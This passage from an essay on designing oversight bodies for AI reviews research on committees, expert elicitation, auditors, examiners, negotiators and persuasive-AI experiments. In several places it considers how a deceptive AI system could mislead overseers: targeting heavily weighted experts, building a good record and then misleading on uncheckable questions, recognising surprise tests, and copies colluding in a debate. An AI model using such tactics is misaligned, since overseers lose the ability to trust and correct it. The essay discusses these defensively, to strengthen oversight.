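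None of these arguments establishes an exact best size for a committee. In Blinder and Morgan's laboratory experiments, groups of eight set interest rates about as well as groups of four, after adjusting for members' skill. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because politics affects the size of a committee. In *Central Bank Boards Around the World* (2008), Helge Berger, Volker Nitsch and Tonny Lybek found that larger and more diverse countries tended to have larger boards. If such a country has higher inflation, the size of its committee may not be the cause.

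The Bank of England publishes how each member of its rate-setting committee votes, which lets researchers compare outsiders with insiders. In *Delayed Doves* (2008), Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon found that outsiders at first voted much like insiders but began to favour lower interest rates after about a year. Outsiders can also change a decision. In August 2005, all four joined one insider to cut rates, outvoting the governor, Mervyn King, and three other insiders.

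Outsiders may vote differently because they have different goals or because they assess the economy differently. Hansen, McMahon and Carlos Velasco Rivera tried to separate these explanations in *Preferences or Private Assessments on a Monetary Policy Committee?* (2014). They estimated that insiders assessed the economy more precisely and were somewhat more willing to raise rates, and found that the committee gained from combining its members' assessments. The estimates depend on a model of how members vote, since nobody knows what would have happened under a different interest rate. The results suggest that outsiders can add useful information even if they are individually less accurate, but that they need good access to staff and data.

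Votes can also hide disagreement. Ellen Meade compared transcripts of the Federal Reserve's meetings with its official votes in *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005). Members disagreed with the chair's proposal about 30% of the time in discussion, but only 7.5% of their votes were dissents. An oversight body that records only its final vote could lose most of the evidence that its members had doubts.

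### One round of Delphi, and one of estimate-discuss-estimate

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s as a method for combining experts' estimates without a meeting. For example, a five-member oversight body could use it to estimate the chance that outside testers will break a model's safeguards within three months.

1. Each member privately sends an estimate and a reason to a facilitator. The estimates are 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%.
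2. The facilitator tells everyone that the median is 15% and that the middle three estimates run from 10% to 40%. The facilitator also circulates the reasons without names. The member who said 60% has written that testers broke a similar safeguard in two weeks.
3. Each member privately revises their estimate or leaves it alone. The new estimates are 10%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 50%.
4. The facilitator takes the new median, 30%, or starts another round.

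An estimate-discuss-estimate round starts with the same private estimates, but members then meet. They might discover that two of them counted only a complete failure of the safeguards, while the others counted partial failures too. After agreeing on a definition, they estimate again in private, without having to agree on a number. If they now say 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 45%, their average is 31%. In the IDEA protocol, a modern version whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each person gives a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess.

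Delphi hides who said what, so members have less reason to defer to a senior colleague. A meeting makes it easier to clear up misunderstandings but lets a confident speaker dominate. In both methods, members make their second estimate privately, so they can change their minds, or refuse to, without an audience.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. Many participants were students answering factual questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists judging new risks. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups that estimated, talked and estimated again did better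 than Delphi groups.

Convergence is poor evidence that a Delphi panel is right. In an early RAND exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer reported in 1963 that the estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Nobody could check the answer, and members may have just moved towards the middle. The facilitator also chooses which reasons to circulate, so an oversight body should not let the developer or the AI system under review act as facilitator.

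### Weighting experts by test questions

Delphi gives every expert equal weight, while Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers to these questions, but the analyst does or soon will.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a high value with a 95% chance. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. With N questions, let sᵢ be the share of answers that actually fall in each of these four ranges and pᵢ the expected share. The analyst calculates

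2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The analyst takes this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three experts who each answered ten questions.

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
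|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert C is overconfident, because C's ranges should contain nine of the ten answers but contain only four. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Even if C's information score were twice A's, A would have more than 200 times C's weight. But A also gets more than twice B's weight if their information scores are equal, although A and B differ on only one answer. Ten questions can therefore expose severe overconfidence, but they are an unreliable basis for fine distinctions between experts.

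In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. Reusing the questions favors the method, so they also set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information.

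The method owes this success to its narrower ranges. On questions that were not used to set the weights, its combined estimates were less well calibrated than equally weighted ones, but about twice as informative. An oversight body that mainly fears missing a disaster may prefer a wider range that is more likely to contain the true value.

Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that earlier tests had not shown that weighting experts by performance had a reliable advantage on new questions. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and tested them on the missing question. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it worst. The later tests answer part of Clemen's criticism by holding back several questions at once, but they still use questions with known answers, so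 they can't show that the same experts are best at judging an unprecedented danger.

These tests keep the panel fixed and change only how much each member counts, so they isolate the effect of weighting better than most studies of real committees. However, one or two experts often get most of the weight. If a persuasive AI system learned who they were, it could move the body's estimate by persuading them alone. A body that uses Cooke's method could reduce this risk by keeping the weights secret and comparing the weighted result with a simple median.

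## Auditors, inspectors and negotiators

Auditors, bank examiners and police negotiators are the nearest human parallel to a liaison team. They deal with the other party directly, sometimes for years, whereas members of an expert panel usually hear from a company at a formal meeting. Direct contact lets auditors, examiners and negotiators learn things that outsiders can't, but it also gives the other party a chance to influence them.

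### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

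The original system had sensible safeguards. Each audit team had four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical plant in the trial, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

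The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
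- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading attracts little attention.

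| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new one.

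About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

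The dirtiest plants made almost all the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants less than 50% over the limit. Honest reports from a liaison team may likewise change little unless the developer expects the deciding members to act on them.

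### Four changes at once

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor might keep a higher fee and still file a false report, or pass some of the money back to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the work properly if the fee doesn't cover it.

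The evidence on individual changes is weaker. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if their work there had recently been backchecked. The researchers did not randomise either comparison.

The trial is still the best evidence in this field for institutional independence. The old audit teams had varied training and limited terms, but many filed false reports when the plants chose and paid them. An AI company that keeps its 2026 commitment to hire outside auditors but chooses and pays them itself would recreate that arrangement.

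Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that India's new national rules also provide for random assignment. Random assignment would be harder for AI. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while few organisations can test the most advanced models. Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an AI auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client. Backchecks would also be harder, because a second team must repeat the first team's measurements, and nobody can measure a model's safety as directly as the particles in smoke.

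### What bank examiners learn up close

US bank examiners meet managers, inspect records and give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of companies that own banks. Earlier ratings, financial data and market prices explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers then looked at when examiners departed from the predicted rating.

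The average departure from the predicted rating was about 12% larger when examiners worked on site, and about 15% smaller when their office was at least 50 miles from the bank. Working on site mattered mainly at privately held banks, which the public knows less about. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners who work close to a bank learn things that aren't in the data. They also cite Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that banks took more risk after regulators closed nearby offices. But departures from the data aren't always improvements, since banks that received better ratings than predicted later had slightly more bad loans.

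Much of what examiners learn up close is about people. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts*, found that the quality of a bank's management, the most subjective of six component ratings, accounted for about half the weight in the overall rating. They suggest that examiners may rely too much on face-to-face impressions. Yet examiners' ratings predicted later problems better than a simple algorithm using financial data did. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, examiners rated it unsatisfactory overall because they doubted its management, although they rated everything else as fair.

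A liaison team's impression of an AI system could also be useful, but a system trained to please the people it talks to may make a good impression whether or not it is safe. Agarwal and colleagues found that moderate limits on examiners' discretion made ratings more informative and less erratic. A liaison team could apply this by answering a fixed list of questions about each conversation before giving an overall view.

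### Rotation

Organisations often move auditors and inspectors to new clients before they get too friendly with the old ones. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

The strongest support for rotation comes from a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) found that officers hid bad news that reflected poorly on their ability. When they expected to hand a borrower over, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because reporting a problem hurt an officer's career less than having a successor discover it. A liaison member who has vouched for an AI system's honesty has a similar reason to play down later signs of deception. Announcing a handover date could weaken that motive, as long as the successor checks the earlier reports.

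Rotation seems to do less for company audits. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to be replaced after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improves them. Their data covered 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

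The lost knowledge takes time to replace. Audit hours rose after a handover, then fell as the new partner settled in. Handovers were more disruptive when several team members left together, but still less disruptive than a change of audit firm. Gipper told CFO Dive that firms prepare by having the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one. Shadowing could explain why rotation did so little harm, but it might also pass on the outgoing partner's blind spots.

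The main argument for rotating bank supervisors is that they may grow too close to the banks they oversee. *Bank Supervision* (2024), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that two of the three federal bank regulators move senior staff every five years. The third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), doesn't require this of the case managers who communicate with large banks. Examiners described informal meetings between case managers and banks that may have been inappropriate. The FDIC replied that case managers work away from the banks and are themselves a safeguard against examiners getting too close. GAO has since repeated its recommendation, but it did not measure in the report whether rotation improves supervision.

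Rotation also makes a verdict depend more on who is on duty. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a healthy bank deserving a rating of 2 had a 4.2% chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory rating just because of the examiner it drew, and a 5% chance of getting an undeserved 1.

However, differences between examiners can be informative, especially if they work for different organisations. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. If only state supervisors had rotated among themselves, nobody would have noticed how lenient they were as a group.

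These results favour moving liaison members one at a time, with an overlap, and sometimes bringing in a successor from another organisation. They don't establish how long a term should be.

### The negotiator, the coach and the commander

When someone takes hostages, police usually don't let the negotiator make the decisions. The FBI's Crisis Negotiation Unit recommends at least three negotiators. The primary negotiator talks to the hostage-taker, a coach listens and suggests what to say, and a team leader helps plan the strategy. An incident commander outside the team makes the decisions. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Crisis Negotiations Teams* lets negotiators choose their technique, subject to review, but leaves decisions about hostages, suspects and tactics to the commander.

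Practitioners give several reasons for this arrangement. An article on the police website Police1 argues that one person can't give the subject undivided attention while handling everything else, and that stress often leaves negotiators unsure what to say next. Police trainers add that a negotiator who can't grant a demand can honestly say that someone else must decide, which gains time. The commander can weigh the options without answering the hostage-taker's appeals.

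The separation can also cause problems. *Negotiation Concepts for Commanders* explains that the FBI created a course for commanders because those who don't understand negotiation may hinder the negotiating team. The deciding members of an oversight body would similarly need to know enough about AI to understand what their liaison team is doing.

No study appears to compare the outcomes of incidents handled with and without this division of work, so the case for it rests on experience. Research by Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, offers some indirect support. It found that a credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The two teams may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

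Another difference is that police negotiators mostly try to change the other person's mind, while a liaison team tries to find out the truth without being talked out of it. The coach's role may therefore be the most useful part to copy. A second liaison member could listen without taking part and write a separate account before the two compare notes. This would catch slips and omissions, but not an argument that convinces both of them.

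### One AI system and many inspectors

Auditors and negotiators deal with people, who have limits that an AI system lacks. The Program on Negotiation's *Police Negotiation Techniques from the NYPD Crisis Negotiations Team* describes a New York police incident that lasted well over 50 hours and involved 17 negotiators. Police can relieve a tired negotiator, but a lone hostage-taker has no replacement. An AI system doesn't get tired in a long conversation, but the humans do, so a liaison team needs short sessions and the right to end them.

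One AI system can talk to every member of an oversight body and to its outside auditors at the same time, whereas a plant manager in Gujarat can't talk to every auditor there at once. Random assignment would stop the developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but all the auditors could still hear the same misleading argument from the system. Bank examiners can interview several employees separately and compare their stories, and the bank can replace a dishonest manager and keep the rest of its staff. Two copies of one AI system are not independent witnesses, because they are likely to share any tendency to mislead.

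Rotation also works differently here, because a new liaison member starts with little experience of the system, while the system may have records of its conversations with every previous member. If the liaison members also vote, rotation exposes more voters to the system, so it is safer to rotate people who don't vote. Suppose that each of five voting members takes a turn and has a 20% chance of being permanently persuaded. The system then has about a 6% chance of winning over a majority.

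Overseers also have some advantages with an AI system that they lack with people. If the developer gives them enough access, they can reset the system and ask it the same question a hundred times with small changes. They can check its answers without warning. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for that day, but the backchecks were unannounced. A surprise check on an AI system offers the same protection only if the system can't recognise it as a test.

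## Experiments with persuasive AI

Researchers have recently measured how much AI systems can change people's minds in conversation, including on questions with known answers. Most participants were students or paid volunteers who decided only for themselves. No experiment appears to have exposed a deliberating committee to a single persuasive AI and scored the committee's decision. The evidence relevant to oversight bodies therefore comes from individuals who talked to a persuasive AI and from groups that used AI in other ways.

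### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their view, and rated the statement again. On average, the chats lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

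*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they persuaded more.

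| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

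*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It covered few studies, and the results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about current systems because they used newer models in live conversation against people with proven skill. Even those models are weaker than the best ones available now.

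The effects fade slowly. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to one model remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. An oversight body could reduce the effect by waiting a few weeks between its last conversation with a system and its vote. This would help little if members kept talking to the system, and a third of the effect might still remain after a month.

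### Many claims, true or false

Both studies suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In 2025, the most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model personal details about the participant added only about 0.4 points, which suggests that keeping members' personal details from a system would give them little protection. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which AI was more likely than people to increase agreement in conversation.

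Limiting the system's output may work better. In the 2026 study, the AI normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When the researchers made it write about 55 words and take about 90 seconds, as the debaters did, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Its persuasive effect fell by roughly 30%, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A liaison team could impose similar limits, though it would also receive less useful information.

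Written answers may be safer still. In a 2025 study, conversations with a model were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But a long technical report could contain far more claims than a conversation or a short message, and neither study tested such reports.

The extra claims were often less accurate. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to invent facts, which made it less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason the model is persuasive.

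Participants in the 2026 study rarely noticed false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Members' impressions of a system's honesty are therefore nearly useless for detecting false claims, and an oversight body needs someone to check claims against outside sources. Fact-checking would still not catch a system that misleads by selecting which true facts to present.

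### From a shift in opinion to a changed vote

None of these averages measures π, the chance that a member follows the AI in the opinion-leader model. Suppose an AI moves each of five members 14 points towards release on a 100-point scale, and members vote for release if they end above 50. If they all start at 30, they end at 44 and no vote changes, but if they all start at 40, they end at 54 and every vote changes.

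Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who initially opposed a statement supported it after talking to the AI, although the average shift was only about 14 points. Even the 48% isn't an estimate of π, because some of these people may have started close to the middle or changed their minds for other reasons, and political questions have no agreed right answer.

The results also depend on what researchers ask people to rate. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines experiments in which AI systems talked people out of conspiracy theories. Participants often rated a summary that included their own evidence, so a lower rating could mean they had given up one argument but still believed the theory. A member of an oversight body could similarly concede a point to an AI system without changing their vote.

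Questions with known answers allow a better estimate of π. Liu and colleagues paid people to answer ten quiz questions correctly, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another person, paid to persuade, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued for the right or the wrong answer to each question at random. A follow-up tested the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on a partly different set of questions. The last two columns give the π that would produce these results. When the persuader argues for the wrong answer, π is the share of correct answers lost, and when the persuader argues for the right answer, it is the share of errors removed.

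| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader right | Persuader wrong | π if right | π if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 0.34 | 0.23 |

No single π describes any of these persuaders, because people followed good advice more often than bad advice. This is encouraging, since the opinion-leader model assumes that followers can't tell the difference. But Claude still influenced people a lot when it was wrong. If five members resembled the average quiz taker and Claude misled them independently, their majority's accuracy would fall from 84.0% to 59.5%.

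The same figures can be used to calculate how honest an adviser must be to help. A lone quiz taker would gain from Claude's advice if it argued for the right answer more than 55% of the time, but a group of five deciding by majority vote would gain only if it did so more than 67% of the time. The 67% threshold is based on the assumption that Claude persuades members independently, which the experiment could not test because each quiz taker worked alone.

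### When a good record makes an AI more dangerous

Members of an oversight body may talk to the same system for months, which gives them time to learn whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn this. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. On the first four, the adviser was always right, always wrong or right half the time.

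In one of the four experiments, the fifth question was always one the participant had answered correctly and confidently, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the AI changed the participant's answer.

| AI's record on the first four questions | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

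Participants who learned the right answer after each question became much more wary of the AI that was always wrong. Without this feedback, the AI's bad record did not detectably protect participants. Members of an oversight body will often lack such feedback, because nobody can tell them whether a system's account of its own dangers was true.

The 67% is just as worrying, because these participants had confirmed four times that the AI was right, and most then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Another experiment, in which the adviser was right on half of the final questions, found a similar effect of reputation. The AI persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, a perfect record made little difference (51% compared with 45%). A system that is accurate whenever members can check it may therefore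 be especially persuasive on a question they can't check.

Liu and colleagues found more evidence of learning. Claude's influence fell by about one percentage point per question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for others. The results may differ because of the type of question. Someone who knows a piece of trivia can catch an adviser in a falsehood, but few people can do that with an unfamiliar physics problem.

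An oversight body could use this by mixing in questions that its members can already answer, but that the system has no reason to think they can. A false answer would be valuable evidence, but a true answer should count for much less, since a system that misleads only about important matters would also pass this test.

Participants also struggled to tell mistakes from deception. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, people judged roughly how often the AI had been wrong, but rated it about equally likely that the errors were accidental or that the AI had been deliberately instructed to make them. The difference matters for oversight because a developer may be able to correct a mistaken system by giving it better information, while a deceptive system could misuse that information.

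### Who is harder to mislead

Confidence gives some protection against persuasion. In the experiment with confident correct answers, the odds that an adviser would persuade someone fell by about 24% for each additional 10 points of initial confidence. But some confident people also kept a wrong answer after the AI had correctly explained the right one. An appointments panel that selects for stubbornness would therefore choose members who are more likely to resist correct advice as well as misleading advice.

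People who enjoy effortful thinking (a trait psychologists call need for cognition) resisted persuasion best, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Both findings are correlational, so they don't show that a panel could make a body safer by screening candidates with a questionnaire. But a liaison team still has reason to treat compliments from a system as a warning sign.

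In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the AI was more persuasive than humans even among people who knew more about the issue. Its lead was 5.4 points in that group and 7.0 among people who knew less. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they don't directly show how much knowledge reduces the AI's influence. The experiments also tested ordinary members of the public, not specialists in their own fields. A virologist, for example, may be much harder to mislead about viruses.

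Mild warnings did not prevent persuasion. Jones and colleagues told all participants that the adviser might be wrong and to think critically. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Neither study had a comparison group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped a little. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. The experiments did not train people to resist persuasion. The coaching in the 2026 study was for the human persuaders, and it did not significantly improve their results.

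The strongest protection in these experiments was prompt, reliable feedback, which depends more on the body's procedures than on its members' characters. Members could learn to judge a system's reliability on matters that outside testers can settle within days. However, Jones and colleagues found that the same feedback also made people place too much trust in an AI with a good record.

### Judging two AI systems that disagree

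In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer, right or wrong. A liaison team that talks to one system is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

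Carro and colleagues describe how the evidence on debate developed. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found less benefit when the debaters had no extra information. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognising right answers.

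In Carro and colleagues' own experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was the debater or consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, while it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group started well below chance, so some of its improvement could have come from people abandoning wrong beliefs and guessing. With fewer than 100 people in each group, chance could also explain the final gap of about nine percentage points.

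The consultancy result fits the quiz experiments. The consultant argued for each answer equally often, so its good and bad advice could cancel out. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1, so the net effect would also be close to zero if the two were equally common.

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. After a debate, though, confident people were more likely to be right. Among people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An oversight body that gives more weight to confident members should therefore do so only after they have heard both sides.

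Debate looks most promising when the systems know things the judge does not, which is the usual situation in AI oversight. However, the experiments required one debater to defend the truth. If two copies of a system both favour release, they might avoid the most damaging argument against release. A body that uses debate should include an opponent from another source and still check important claims independently.

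### Groups with an AI in the room

Several experiments have added AI to group discussions, usually as a helper. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about three job candidates. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and challenged the group when it seemed to be agreeing too soon. The facilitator did not know which candidate was best.

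All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI facilitator and 32.6% of those without it. It made no difference whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. This measure counted a group as wrong when only two members chose correctly, so it exaggerates the benefit for an oversight body that decides by majority. The facilitator made unanimity much more likely, so some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement.

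Even with a facilitator, members also kept most of their private facts to themselves. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7 on average, compared with 1.9 when the facilitator sent private messages and 2.3 when the messages went to the whole group. Only the increase with whole-group messages was statistically significant.

An earlier, larger experiment was less encouraging. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports results from 281 groups that chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator led members to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final decision. The two experiments used different tasks, models and interventions, so they don't show which of these explains the different results. Together they give reasonable support for trying an AI facilitator that has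 no stake in the result, but not for relying on one.

AI can also act as the dissenter. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve groups' risk predictions under the right conditions. An AI may suit this role better than a person, since unpopularity won't deter it. It might still be less effective than a person who really disagrees, as human devil's advocates are.

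*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. AI-written counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made members more satisfied. In another condition, junior members could privately send objections for the AI to rephrase and post as its own. They then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study measured members' experience, so it can't show whether the groups decided better. It suggests that an anonymous channel is a poor substitute for protecting the person who objects.

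An AI that takes sides could influence an oversight body more than a single member does. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that when AI recommendations on moral dilemmas came with reasons, people conformed to them about as much as to a human majority. When the same recommendations came without reasons, people dismissed them as the mistakes of a "soulless machine". An oversight body that lets a system join its discussions should not assume that members will treat it as just one voice among six.

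It is unclear whether people who talk to each other correct an AI's errors or spread them. The nearest evidence comes from Carro and colleagues, who found that groups' accuracy barely changed when they discussed a debate they had read. When people discussed it with two AI systems that argued for opposite answers, their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) links the benefit of discussion to differences in what members know and how certain they are. If that link holds, members who have all heard the same AI argument have less to gain from discussing it.

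### When members share an assistant

Members may also use AI to summarise documents or check their reasoning. If they all use the same assistant, they could share its errors even if it is not deceptive.

Panels of AI judges are an extreme example, because copies of one model share almost everything. Carro and colleagues gave the judges opposing beliefs about a topic, let them read a debate, and then had them discuss it. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Panels that had to reach a consensus did worst. When most judges started with the correct general belief, discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%.

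Panels that combined different models did better. In these panels of three, members in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also instructed to have different personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the models alone.

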